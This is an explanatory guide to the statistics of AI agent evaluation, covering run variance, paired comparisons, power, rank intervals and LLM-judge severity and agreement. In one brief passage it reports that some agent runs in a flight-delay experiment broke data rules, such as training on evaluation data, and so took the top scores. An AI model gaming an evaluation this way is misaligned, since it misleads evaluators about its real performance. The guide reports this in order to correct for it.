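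Three passes give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the averages follow a bell curve, an observed standard deviation of 2.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 1.3 to about 16, so these figures do not show that Hy4-Preview is less consistent than GPT-6 Astra.

The measurements closest to report writing come from *DR Tulu* (2025), a project on training research agents. GPT-4.1, with a search tool, answered the same questions twice, and an AI judge scored the long answers. The two scores for a question differed by an average of 17.1 points on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, and 9.8 points on ResearchQA. If scores follow a bell curve, the average gap between two results is 1.13 standard deviations, which gives a standard deviation for one answer's score of about 15 points on HealthBench and 9 on ResearchQA. Before rounding, the ResearchQA figure corresponds to a variance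 of about 76, close to the 80 in the invented example.

*GameAnything* (2026) reports a similar spread for an agent that builds game worlds. Across two comparable runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 40 tasks, the standard deviation of a task's score averaged 7.6 points. Sonnet ranked second of nine agents in both runs, but its lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed considerably.

Some agents' scores hardly vary between runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each and received the same partial-credit score in all five runs on 48 of them. More runs per task would add almost no information in that case.

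The table gives each of these results as the standard deviation of one run's score on one task. All the figures include noise from scoring.

| Source | Type of score | Standard deviation on one task (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Pass/fail | About 34, calculated from the median spread |
| Ji and colleagues | Pass/fail | About 23 for the two cheaper agents, 35 for the two stronger ones |
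| *DR Tulu* | Graded by an AI judge | About 15 and 9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Graded by running time saved | 7 to 13, from eight agents on an earlier version |
| *GameAnything* | Graded | 7.6 |
| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | Graded by AUC | 1.1 |
| *cua-speedrun* | Graded by partial credit | 0 on 48 of 50 tasks |

Pass/fail results vary more on a single task than graded scores do, because each result is either 0 or 100. An evaluator planning a test of graded reports should therefore not use a coding benchmark's figure for this variation. The AUC standard deviation of 0.011 is about a fifth of the available range, since the starting program already scored 0.715 and the best legitimate run reached 0.770. It looks small because that range is narrow.

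### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each token, which is a word or piece of a word. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory two runs should be identical.

In practice, repeated runs aren't identical even when the model is set to always pick the most probable token. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware, how the work is split between processors and which other requests the server is handling at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. An agent's tools can also add variation, for instance through timing.

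One changed token matters more for an agent than for a chatbot giving a short answer, because everything the agent has written and read becomes input to its next step. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a task in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were the same. In one run, the agent then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while in the other it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

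Across six combinations of model and scaffold, the standard deviation of the pass rate was never lower at temperature 0 than at the recommended temperature, and in four it was higher. With ten passes per setting, the increases could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the expected reduction. Temperature 0 also lowered the pass rate of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% on one of the scaffolds. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to get steadier scores may therefore make the agent perform worse without reducing the variation.

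### What the best of several runs measures

A mean score estimates what a user gets from one attempt. The best score from several runs is useful only to a user who would also make several attempts and can tell which one is best.

For pass/fail tasks, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An analyst can estimate both from a larger number of runs by averaging over every group of k. If an agent passes a task in two runs out of ten, there are 252 ways to choose five of those runs, and 196 of them include a pass. The estimated pass@5 is therefore 78%, although the average pass rate is 20%, and the estimated pass^5 is zero. For DeepSWE-preview on its own training scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues found an average pass rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

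The choice of measure can change the result of a comparison. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on tasks from five business settings. Training raised the average pass rate by 4 to 15 points, depending on the setting. The difference was no longer statistically significant on pass@5, and the two versions were almost indistinguishable on pass@20. This is probably because training made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

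With graded scores, judging agents by their best run favors those that are less consistent. Suppose two agents both average 62, with run-to-run standard deviations of 8 and 12 points. The best of five reports on a task would average about 71 for the first agent and 76 for the second, although a user who asks for one report can expect an average score of 62 from either.

The judge's noise inflates the figure further, because the highest-scoring report is often one that the judge happened to score generously. With the example's rescoring noise, the first agent's top-scoring report out of five would average 72.4 on the score used to select it and 70.3 if the same judge scored it again. Rescoring the chosen report and using only the new score removes this bias.

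Cheating can distort the maximum much more. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the data rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and those ten runs produced the seven highest scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected such runs, then kept the best of three attempts, judged on data the agents were allowed to use. The median result was 0.0081 higher than with a single attempt. Three runs were enough to get a noticeably better model but far too few to tell which agent was better.

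A benchmark can have good reasons to report the best run. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does so because it tests whether agents can discover something new about a scientific problem. On one problem, the agent found the key idea in two of four runs, and for a scientist one discovery is enough. The benchmark is explicitly not meant for ranking agents.

Using the median run instead of the mean can also change an agent's score. An earlier version of Accelerate Bench reported the median of three runs on each task for eight agents. For one of them, Hy3, this gave an overall score of 9.8%, although its three complete passes averaged 11.2%, 12.1% and 12.2%. The median ignores a speedup that an agent achieves in only one of three runs.

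## Deciding whether one agent scores higher than another

Suppose that agent A in the invented example averages 68 on the 30 tasks and agent B averages 62, each with a standard error of 2.48 points. If both agents attempted the same 30 tasks, chance alone would produce a gap of 6 points or more only about 1% of the time. Many readers would still conclude that the agents may be equally good, because their 95% intervals overlap (A's runs from 63.1 to 72.9 and B's from 57.1 to 66.9).

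### Why overlapping error bars mislead

The two intervals overlap unless the averages are more than 9.7 points apart (2 × 1.96 × 2.48). Equally good agents rarely end up that far apart, because one would have to be very lucky and the other very unlucky. If the agents attempted separate sets of tasks, their errors are independent, so the variances add. The standard error of the difference is then √(2.48² + 2.48²), or 3.50 points, and a gap of 6.9 points is significant.

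Nicholls (2016), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2*, describes informal polls in which scientists looked at pairs of bars with error bars. A large majority called one pair statistically equivalent because the error bars overlapped, but the difference was significant. If two 95% intervals do not overlap, however, the difference is significant.

Some rules of thumb allow for this. In simulations, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that checking whether 84% intervals overlap comes closest to a test at the usual 5% level. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* repeats another rule, that two averages should be about three standard errors apart to count as different. Both rules are for separate samples, which for agents would mean separate sets of tasks. If the agents share tasks, the right interval to use would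 change with each pair of agents, and in the invented example it would be a 63% interval.

### Subtracting scores task by task

A paired comparison avoids the problem by working with the differences directly:

1. Average each agent's scores within each task.
2. Subtract B's average from A's on every task.
3. Take the mean of these differences. Its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

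A hard task lowers both agents' scores, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared difficulty. In the invented example, with two runs per task, each agent's remaining variance is 36 (agent-by-task) + 32 (runs) + 8 (rescoring noise) = 76. The variance for the difference is therefore 152, and the standard error is √(152/30), or 2.25 points instead of 3.50.

Comparing the two agents' scores also cancels out the judge's severity, because the same judge scored both. Any preference the judge has for one agent's style still affects the comparison, so the result only shows which agent this judge scores higher.

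Nicholls gives an example of how much information separate averages leave out. Method A averages 5.0 and method B averages 4.0, each with an error bar of ±1.0, so the difference is not significant if the errors are independent. But if A beat B on all ten test systems, the chance of that result with equally good methods would be about one in a thousand.

The gain depends on how strongly the two agents' task scores are correlated. Miller gives the relation, where r is the correlation:

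standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

In the invented example, r is 108/184, or 0.59. A reader can't compute the paired standard error from two published averages and their standard errors alone, so Miller asks developers to also publish the differences, their standard errors and the correlations. If the tasks come in groups, the analyst applies the clustered formula to the differences.

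*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared seven coding agents this way. Each agent attempted 100 programming tasks five times and could earn partial credit under a weighted list of criteria. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5 ± 3.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0 ± 4.3, so their intervals overlap. But the paired difference was 6.5 points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5, which excludes zero.

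The two best agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were 3.6 points apart, with an interval from −1.4 to 9.7. Their task scores had a correlation of only 0.42, and on 14 tasks they differed by 40 points or more. Comparing them task by task still narrowed the interval from about ±7.2 points to ±5.5, but not enough to tell which agent scores higher.

Vrdoljak and colleagues computed these intervals by bootstrapping over tasks. Each draw has to keep both agents' scores on a task together, or the benefit of pairing is lost. They also ran a sign-flip test, which doesn't assume a bell curve. If two agents are equally good, the difference on any task could as easily have gone the other way, so the test flips the signs of the task differences at random, here 20,000 times. The p-value is the share of these repetitions in which the mean difference is at least as far from zero as the real one. For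 the top two agents it was 0.20, so equally good agents would show a gap at least this large about 20% of the time.

### The significance threshold and the detectable difference

A gap between two agents' average scores is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors of the difference, which is 4.4 points for the paired comparison in the invented example. A smaller gap is compatible with no real difference. Using the t multiplier for 30 tasks raises the threshold to 4.6 points.

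An evaluator planning a test also needs to know how large a real difference the test would probably detect. If A is truly 4.4 points better, the observed gap will fall below 4.4 by chance about half the time, and the test will miss the difference. For an 80% chance of detection (80% "power"), the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or 6.3 points.

| Invented example, two runs per task | Separate sets of 30 tasks | Same 30 tasks |
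|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| Significance threshold (1.96 standard errors) | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Difference detected 80% of the time (2.8 standard errors) | 9.8 | 6.3 |

Papers use nearly the same name for two quantities: the score difference that just reaches significance, and the larger true difference that an evaluation would detect 80% of the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses "minimum detectable difference" for the first. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) uses "minimum effect size detectable" for the second, which is 2.8 standard errors, and Miller's "Minimum Detectable Effect" also includes the power requirement. Detecting a given difference 80% of the time takes about twice as many tasks as making that difference equal the significance threshold, so an evaluator who confuses the two may run about half the tasks needed.

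The number of tasks needed for 80% power is 7.85 times the variance of the task differences, divided by the square of the true gap to be detected. In the invented example, detecting a gap of 3 points would take 7.85 × 152/9, or about 133 tasks with two runs each. The 7.85 is 2.8 squared, and with small samples the 2.8 rises slightly. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses 2.88 for 36 tasks and 2.97 for 18.

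With only 30 tasks, a true gap of 3 points would reach significance about 27% of the time. When it did, the observed gap would be above the 4.4-point threshold, overstating the true gap by at least 1.4 points. Reporting only the significant results from small tests therefore tends to exaggerate the gaps between agents.

A result below the threshold doesn't show that two agents are equal. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), graders accepted 9.5% of the reports from each of two agents and 21.4% of those from a third, but paired tests on the 70 prompts graded for all three agents detected no difference between any pair.

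For accept/reject verdicts, only the prompts on which two agents get different verdicts show which is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that the detectable difference therefore depends on how often the two disagree. The smallest true gap with an 80% chance of being detected is about 2.8 × √(share of prompts with different verdicts/number of prompts). If two agents get different verdicts on a quarter of 70 prompts, that gap is about 17 points. Failing to detect a difference on 70 prompts is thus weak evidence that the agents are equally good.

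With enough tasks, almost any difference becomes significant, even one too small to matter. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) uses a margin of 2 percentage points for a practical advantage when there is no better rule. In the invented example, A's lead of 6 points has a 95% interval from 1.4 to 10.6, so A is very probably better, but possibly by less than 2 points.

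### More runs per task

Pairing also changes the best way to use a budget, because repeating tasks helps more in a paired comparison than it does for one agent's average. Each agent's between-task variance is 144, but 108 of that comes from shared difficulty and cancels in the comparison, leaving 36. The variance from runs and rescoring, which is 80 for a single run, is then the larger part.

The earlier formula for the most cost-effective number of runs per task still applies, with 36 in place of 144. If preparing a task costs as much as four runs for each agent tested (eight runs in total for two agents), the best number of runs per agent on each task rises from about 1.5 to √(4 × 80/36), or about 3. The table shows what a budget worth 180 runs per agent would buy.

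| Plan (invented example) | Standard error of one agent's average | Standard error of a paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| 36 tasks, one run each | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| 30 tasks, two runs each | 2.48 | 2.25 |
| 25 tasks, three runs each | 2.61 | 2.24 |
| 22 tasks, four runs each | 2.73 | 2.26 |

Two to four runs per task work about equally well for comparing two agents. A single run per task is clearly worse, unless tasks cost nothing to prepare, in which case one run on each of many tasks is best.

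Wang compared results from more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that prediction noise (run-to-run variation) was usually larger than data noise (variation between questions). In a paired comparison, data noise includes only the variation between questions that affects the two models differently. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about a sixth.

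Pairing and averaging work best together. For typical pairs of models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of 11 percentage points for significance. Either pairing or averaging many answers per problem reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

As a shortcut for tests with one answer per question, Wang also says that the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's average. In the invented example with one run per task, the two happen to be close, at 2.78 for the difference and 2.73 for one agent's average.

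All of Wang's data come from tests that mark answers right or wrong, and partial-credit scores can behave differently. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the intervals for run-to-run variation alone were ±1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and ±1.5 for GPT-6 Astra, or about ±2.4 for the difference between them. The full paired interval was about ±5.5. Unlimited runs per task would have narrowed it only to about ±5.0, so telling these two agents apart would take more tasks. An evaluator can make the same calculation from a pilot with two or more runs per task.

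### Comparing many agents at once

Ten agents form 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good and the analyst tests every pair at the usual threshold, there is about a 63% chance that at least one difference will look significant.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. With 45 pairs, each p-value has to be below 0.0011, which raises the threshold in the invented example from 4.4 to 7.3 points. An analyst who decides in advance to compare nine new agents only with the current one makes nine comparisons, so the threshold is 6.2 points.

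Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and detects more real differences. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons. If it is below that threshold, the next p-value only has to be below 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons remaining. The analyst continues this way until a p-value misses its threshold.

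The choice between Bonferroni's and Holm's corrections matters for the seven agents in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, which form 21 pairs. The published interval for the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash implies a p-value of about 0.004, which is above Bonferroni's limit of 0.05/21, or 0.0024. But thirteen other pairs have much larger gaps, and once those pass, Holm's limit is at least 0.05/8, or 0.006. The gap between Fable and Gemini would therefore be significant under Holm's correction. Vrdoljak and colleagues applied that correction only to comparisons with the top agent.

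### Tiers instead of ranks

Vrdoljak and colleagues found evidence for only three of the six differences between adjacent ranks in a list of seven agents. They report four tiers: Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at the top, then Claude Fable 5.1, then Gemini 3.8 Flash, and finally three agents that the test could not separate.

Agents rarely separate into tiers this cleanly. Suppose three agents average 70, 67 and 64, and differences above 5.4 points are significant after correction for three comparisons. The agent with 70 is better than the one with 64, but the agent with 67 can't be distinguished from either. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) places an agent in tier 2 if at least one agent is demonstrably above it, in tier 3 if at least two are, and so on. The agents with 70 and 67 would therefore share tier 1, and the agent with 64 would be in tier 2, even though it can't be distinguished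 from the agent with 67. The method also accounts for repeated checking, which matters for a public leaderboard because each check of incoming results is another chance for a false finding.

Another option is to give each agent a range of possible ranks. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) does this using paired t-tests with Holm's correction. An agent's best possible rank is one more than the number of agents significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of agents minus the number significantly worse than it. If, out of ten agents, two are significantly better than it and five are significantly worse, its range is 3 to 5.

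A simpler method is to bootstrap the tasks, rank the agents in each sample and report the middle 95% of an agent's ranks. This fails when agents are equally good, because the bootstrap treats chance differences in the original scores as real. In simulations with ties, bootstrap ranges contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the t-test ranges. The guarantee for the t-test ranges applies to an agent chosen in advance, and Neuhof and Benjamini warn that it is not enough for claims about an agent picked because of its rank.

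### Why the top score is too high

The agent with the highest score is often good, but it also tends to have been lucky, so its score is biased upward. This bias remains even if the interval for each agent is correct.

Suppose ten equally good agents attempt the same 30 tasks in the invented example. Shared difficulty raises or lowers all ten scores together, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The scores differ because of the remaining variance of 76/30, or 2.53, which is a standard deviation of 1.59 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is on average about 2.4 points too high. With two agents the figure would be 0.9, and with fifty it would be 3.6. The same overstatement occurs when a developer tries ten versions of one agent and publishes the best score. It is usually smaller if the agents really differ,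 because a clearly better agent can win without luck.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 public leaderboards. They drew random samples of tasks, each smaller than the full set, and found the top-scoring agent on each sample. They then measured how far that agent's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. To estimate the overstatement, they averaged these differences and scaled the average to the full number of tasks. Using smaller samples reduces the problem that ordinary bootstrapping has with ties.

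The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had 173 entries, scored on 500 tasks. Two agents shared first place with 79.2%, and the estimate was 0.9 percentage points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across the 14 leaderboards, the estimate ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was for a test with only 50 tasks.

Xu and colleagues checked the method by splitting each set of tasks at random, picking the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The winner's score on the first half was too high by an average of 2.38 points before correction and off by 0.73 afterwards. These errors are larger than those on a full leaderboard because each half has fewer tasks.

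Using 80% rank intervals, the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified contains 13 of the 173 entries. Using 95% intervals, it contains 24. A published tier therefore needs to include its confidence level.

### Confirming a winner on fresh tasks

The simplest way to correct for selection is to run a second test. The evaluator gives the first test's winner and runner-up new tasks of the same kind and compares them using only the new scores. Because this is a single comparison planned in advance, it needs no correction for the other agents in the first test.

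Both agents have to attempt the new tasks. If only the winner did, a lower score could mean either that luck had raised its first score or that the new tasks were harder.

New runs on the old tasks remove only part of the bias. With ten equally good agents, about 1.3 of the 2.4 points come from lucky runs and generous scoring, which we would not expect to recur. The other 1.2 points come from tasks that happen to suit the winner, and these would raise its score again.

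A failed confirmation doesn't prove that the first result was luck. Greenland and colleagues point out that if a difference is real and two studies each have an 80% chance of detecting it, both will do so only 64% of the time. In 32% of cases, one study will be significant and the other will not, even though the agents are the same. The size of the new difference and its interval are therefore more informative than whether it was significant.

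If no new tasks are available, the evaluator can set some aside before the first test, but on a small benchmark this considerably raises the threshold for confirming the winner. Using 15 of the 30 invented tasks to choose the winner and the other 15 to confirm it raises the threshold from 4.4 to 6.2 points.

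## Measuring how judges differ

A second test on fresh tasks corrects for a lucky set of tasks, but if the same judge scores both tests, both results depend on how strict that judge is. The ordinary standard error does not measure this effect. In the invented example, it is 2.48 points however strict the judge is, because severity shifts all 30 task averages equally and leaves their spread unchanged.

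If another judge of the same kind might have done the scoring, the variance of the agent's mean score also has to include judge severity (36) and agent-by-judge variance (4), both in full because there is only one judge:

√(6.13 + 36 + 4) = 6.8 points

The 95% interval around a mean of 62 widens from ±4.9 to ±13.3. Even with unlimited tasks, the standard error would not fall below √40, or 6.3.

The choice of judge affects a comparison of two agents less, because the judge's severity cancels and only the agent-by-judge variance remains. That variance is 4 for each agent, so it adds 2 × 4 = 8 to the variance of the difference. This raises the standard error of the difference from 2.25 to 3.6 points and the significance threshold from 4.4 to 7.1. Agent A's 6-point lead over agent B is therefore significant for this judge but not for judges of this kind in general.

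### A pilot with several judges

To estimate these variances, an evaluator needs a crossed pilot, in which every judge scores the same reports from several agents, each report at least twice. The judges should not know which agent wrote a report or see their earlier scores when they rescore it.

The table shows a small pilot with three judges, three agents and one report per agent. Each cell contains a judge's two scores for a report, with their average in brackets. The numbers are invented, and chosen so that the estimates are close to the example's variances.

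| Invented pilot | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80, 74 (77) | 63, 73 (68) | 61, 57 (59) | 68 |
| Agent B | 62, 66 (64) | 70, 64 (67) | 55, 55 (55) | 62 |
| Agent C | 56, 64 (60) | 59, 55 (57) | 50, 52 (51) | 56 |
| Judge's average | 67 | 64 | 55 | 62 |

**Rescoring noise** is calculated from the nine pairs of scores. Both scores in a pair contain noise, so the noise variance of a single score is half the average squared difference between them. The squared differences add up to 288, so the noise variance is 288/(2 × 9) = 16.

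**Agent-by-judge variance** is estimated from the remainders left after removing the agents' and judges' averages. For agent A and judge 1, the remainder is 77 − 68 − 67 + 62 = 4, so judge 1 scores this agent four points higher than the two averages would predict. The squares of all nine remainders add up to 48. Each row and column of remainders sums to zero, so only (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 of them can vary freely, and their variance is 48/4 = 12. This includes rescoring noise, which has a variance of 16 for a single score and 8 for the average of two. Subtracting the noise gives an agent-by-judge variance of 12 − 8 = 4.

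**Severity** has a variance of 39 − 4 = 35. The 39 is the variance of the judges' averages, which are 67, 64 and 55. The remainders contribute 12/3 = 4 of it, because each average covers three agents.

A real pilot this small would usually miss the true variances by much more. With three judges, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the judges' averages runs from about 3 to 39 points. With ten judges and the same observed spread, it would run from about 4 to 11. More reports or rescoring would hardly narrow the interval, because each judge provides only one example of severity. The estimate of agent-by-judge variance is typically off by about 9, more than twice its own value. It can be negative, in which case analysts usually report zero.

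One report per agent is also too few in practice. If a judge scores agent C's only report unusually low, the cause could be the agent's style or something about that report. With several reports per agent on shared tasks, the analyst can calculate the remainders from each judge's average for each agent. The variation in a judge's disagreement across an agent's reports shows how much judges differ about particular tasks or reports. The invented example assumes this difference is zero.

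### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, which Ji and colleagues used for repeated runs, can also describe judges. For judges, it is the share of the variance in single scores that comes from real differences between the items scored. In the invented example, the real differences between one agent's reports come from tasks (variance 144) and runs (variance 64), for a total of 208. If one judge scores every report twice, the only error is rescoring noise (variance 16), so the coefficient is 208/(208 + 16), or 0.93.

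With different judges, the result depends on the version of the coefficient. The "absolute agreement" version counts severity and agent-by-judge variance as error, giving 208/264, or 0.79. The "consistency" version ignores any constant gap between judges and gives 0.93 again. The ordinary correlation between two judges' scores is also 0.93, because it depends only on whether the scores rise and fall together. Doubling the standard deviation of severity from 6 to 12 points would lower absolute agreement to 0.56 but leave the correlation at 0.93.

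*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used the absolute agreement version to measure how consistently AI judges score the same answer. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each scored two answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per answer, on a scale from 1 to 10. The coefficient was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so 42% and 23% of the variance in their scores was measurement error. The calculation treats one model's repeated scores as if they came from separate judges, so the coefficients give no information about either model's severity.

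Both judges are small, old models, and current ones may be steadier. The test was also deliberately hard, because Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4, so their quality varied little compared with the noise. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the quality of the answers had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have given a coefficient of about 0.92.

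### Reliability statistics from educational testing

Some statistics borrowed from classical test theory are even less informative about the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark science answers against ten-element checklists. The answers were built from known elements, so the correct marks were known.

KR-20 is a common statistic for how consistently a test's items separate strong test takers from weak ones. It was 0.522 on the judge's marks and 0.523 on the correct marks, so a perfect judge would have produced almost the same value. KR-20 is therefore a poor measure of a judge's reliability. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

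Two other statistics are easy to mistake for the accuracy of pass/fail decisions. Even when every decision was correct, one ranged from 0.54 to 0.68 and the other from 0.75 to 0.85. The second counts the choice of checklist elements as error because it treats the ten elements as a sample from a longer list.

Zhu recommends calculating any such coefficient on correct marks as well, so readers can see what a perfect judge would get. The rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections describe the judge more directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the missing elements and rejected only 0.1% of those present, a leniency that the correlation of 0.92 between its totals and the correct totals doesn't show.

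### Two judges on the same reports

*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI judges on reports by ten research agents. The comparison covers 98 tasks in Chinese finance that all ten agents completed, with one report per agent per task. The judges check for analyses that professional financial reports commonly contain, such as a comparison with named competitors. A judge first selects the relevant passages, then answers yes or no for each specific requirement on a list. The answers combine into a completeness score from 0 to 100.

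The first judge was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The second, GPT-6-luna, repeated both steps independently. The two judges also used different reasoning settings, so the study compares two complete judging pipelines.

The GPT judge's scores were 8.0 points lower on average than the DeepSeek judge's. Claude Opus 5.5, the top agent under both judges, scored 59.5 ± 4.3 with the DeepSeek judge and 50.6 ± 4.1 with the GPT judge. The GPT judge's score is well below the 95% interval for the DeepSeek judge's score (55.2 to 63.8), because that interval accounts for the choice of tasks and repeat scoring but not for a change of judge.

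Agreement on individual requirements looked much better. The judges gave the same answer in 85.4% of 81,469 cases. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The DeepSeek judge answered yes 56% of the time and the GPT judge 48%, so they would agree about 50% of the time by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa of 0.71.

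Kappa is a poor measure of how much more severe one judge is than another. In 8,814 of the 11,863 disagreements, the DeepSeek judge gave a yes and the GPT judge gave a no. If the same number of disagreements had split evenly, the two judges would have been equally severe, and kappa would still have been 0.71.

The rankings of the agents were also similar. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Three of the 45 pairs were reversed, so tau was (42 − 3)/45, or 0.87. Its 95% interval over different samples of tasks ran from 0.56 to 0.96.

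| Reversed pair | Scores from the DeepSeek judge | Scores from the GPT judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mimo-V2.6-Pro and Mimo-V2.6-Flash | 57.0 and 57.0 (Pro ahead before rounding) | 48.1 and 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Hunyuan-4-Preview | 56.5 and 56.0 | 47.5 and 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 56.5 and 55.5 | 47.5 and 47.6 |

None of the 28 agent pairs more than two points apart under the DeepSeek judge changed order. Switching judges lowered every agent's average by a similar amount, between 6.3 and 9.0 points. After allowing for repeat-scoring noise, the published averages imply a standard deviation of roughly half a point for agent-by-judge disagreement, versus 2 points in the invented example. The 8-point shift implies a severity variance of about 32 (half its square), close to the example's 36, but this estimate is very rough because it rests on a single difference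 between two judges.

To measure rescoring noise, Wang and colleagues had the DeepSeek judge score 100 of the reports again. The noise had a standard deviation of 4.1 points for one report, which would shrink to 0.42 for an average over 98 tasks. The second scores were also 1.8 points lower on average, a shift not included in the 4.1. A small change in the judge's instructions between the two runs may have caused it. Averaging over more reports would not remove a shift that affects them all.

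One of the researchers, a graduate student in finance, checked 300 of the yes/no decisions without seeing the judges' answers. The student agreed with the DeepSeek judge on 74.3% of them (kappa 0.49) and with the GPT judge on 71.7% (kappa 0.43). These figures can't be compared directly with the 85.4%, because a third of the sample were cases where the two judges disagreed. Weighting the sample to match the full set of decisions raises the student's agreement to about 81% with DeepSeek and 78% with GPT.

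The human answered yes in 22 of the 100 sampled cases where both judges had answered no, so the two judges may well share some errors.

### Similar rankings, different scores

Other benchmarks show the same pattern. In *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with a human on about 96% of 941 decisions about one agent's work (kappa of about 0.90). When Claude Sonnet 5.5 then judged the work of three agents on the same 50 tasks, the percentage of tasks on which an agent met every requirement for the finished work fell sharply.

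| Agent | GPT-5.5 as judge | Sonnet 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 20% | 8% |

The ranking did not change, but Opus's lead over GLM-5.2 shrank from 10 points to 2. Opus scored 54% based on the human's decisions, so Sonnet 5.5 was the unusually strict judge. All-or-nothing scoring magnified the difference because one unmet requirement fails the whole task. The average share of requirements met fell by only 4 to 8 points.

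A judge can also be far too lenient and still rank agents well. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 combinations of AI model and judging method with human verdicts on 931 attempts at smartphone tasks. One combination, based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ranked the agents much as humans did (a correlation of 0.92), but its estimates of their success rates were off by an average of 17 percentage points. It passed 98% of the successful attempts, but 27% of the attempts it passed had failed.

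In the cases that nearly all existing methods got wrong, GPT-5-mini mostly rejected successful attempts (30 of 48), while Qwen mostly accepted failed ones (71 of 78).

### Testing for favoritism and length preference

A crossed pilot shows how much judges disagree, and a regression model can test possible reasons. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, present such models from the UK AI Security Institute. UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short summary of the work, emphasizes that one analysis can assess the agents and the judges together. For scores, the basic idea is:

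expected score = baseline + judge + agent + this judge with this agent + (judge's length effect × report length)

The full models are Bayesian. For scores from 1 to 10, they also estimate the size of each step, because going from 5 to 6 may require a larger improvement than going from 9 to 10.

The "this judge with this agent" term can show whether a judge favors agents built on its own model family. Suppose a judge from family X gives X's agent 70 and Y's agent 62, while a judge from family Y gives them 64 and 61. X's agent leads by 8 points with X's judge and by 3 with Y's. A judge's severity lowers both agents' scores equally, so it doesn't change the lead, and the 5-point difference between the leads suggests favoritism. To tell whether one judge or both are responsible, the evaluator needs scores from people or from a judge of a third family.

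Dubois and colleagues include a human expert in their example. Their estimates suggest that the AI judges favor their own model families, but some of the intervals overlap, so they call for more data. All their examples use simulated scores to demonstrate the method, so the results don't measure how biased real judges are.

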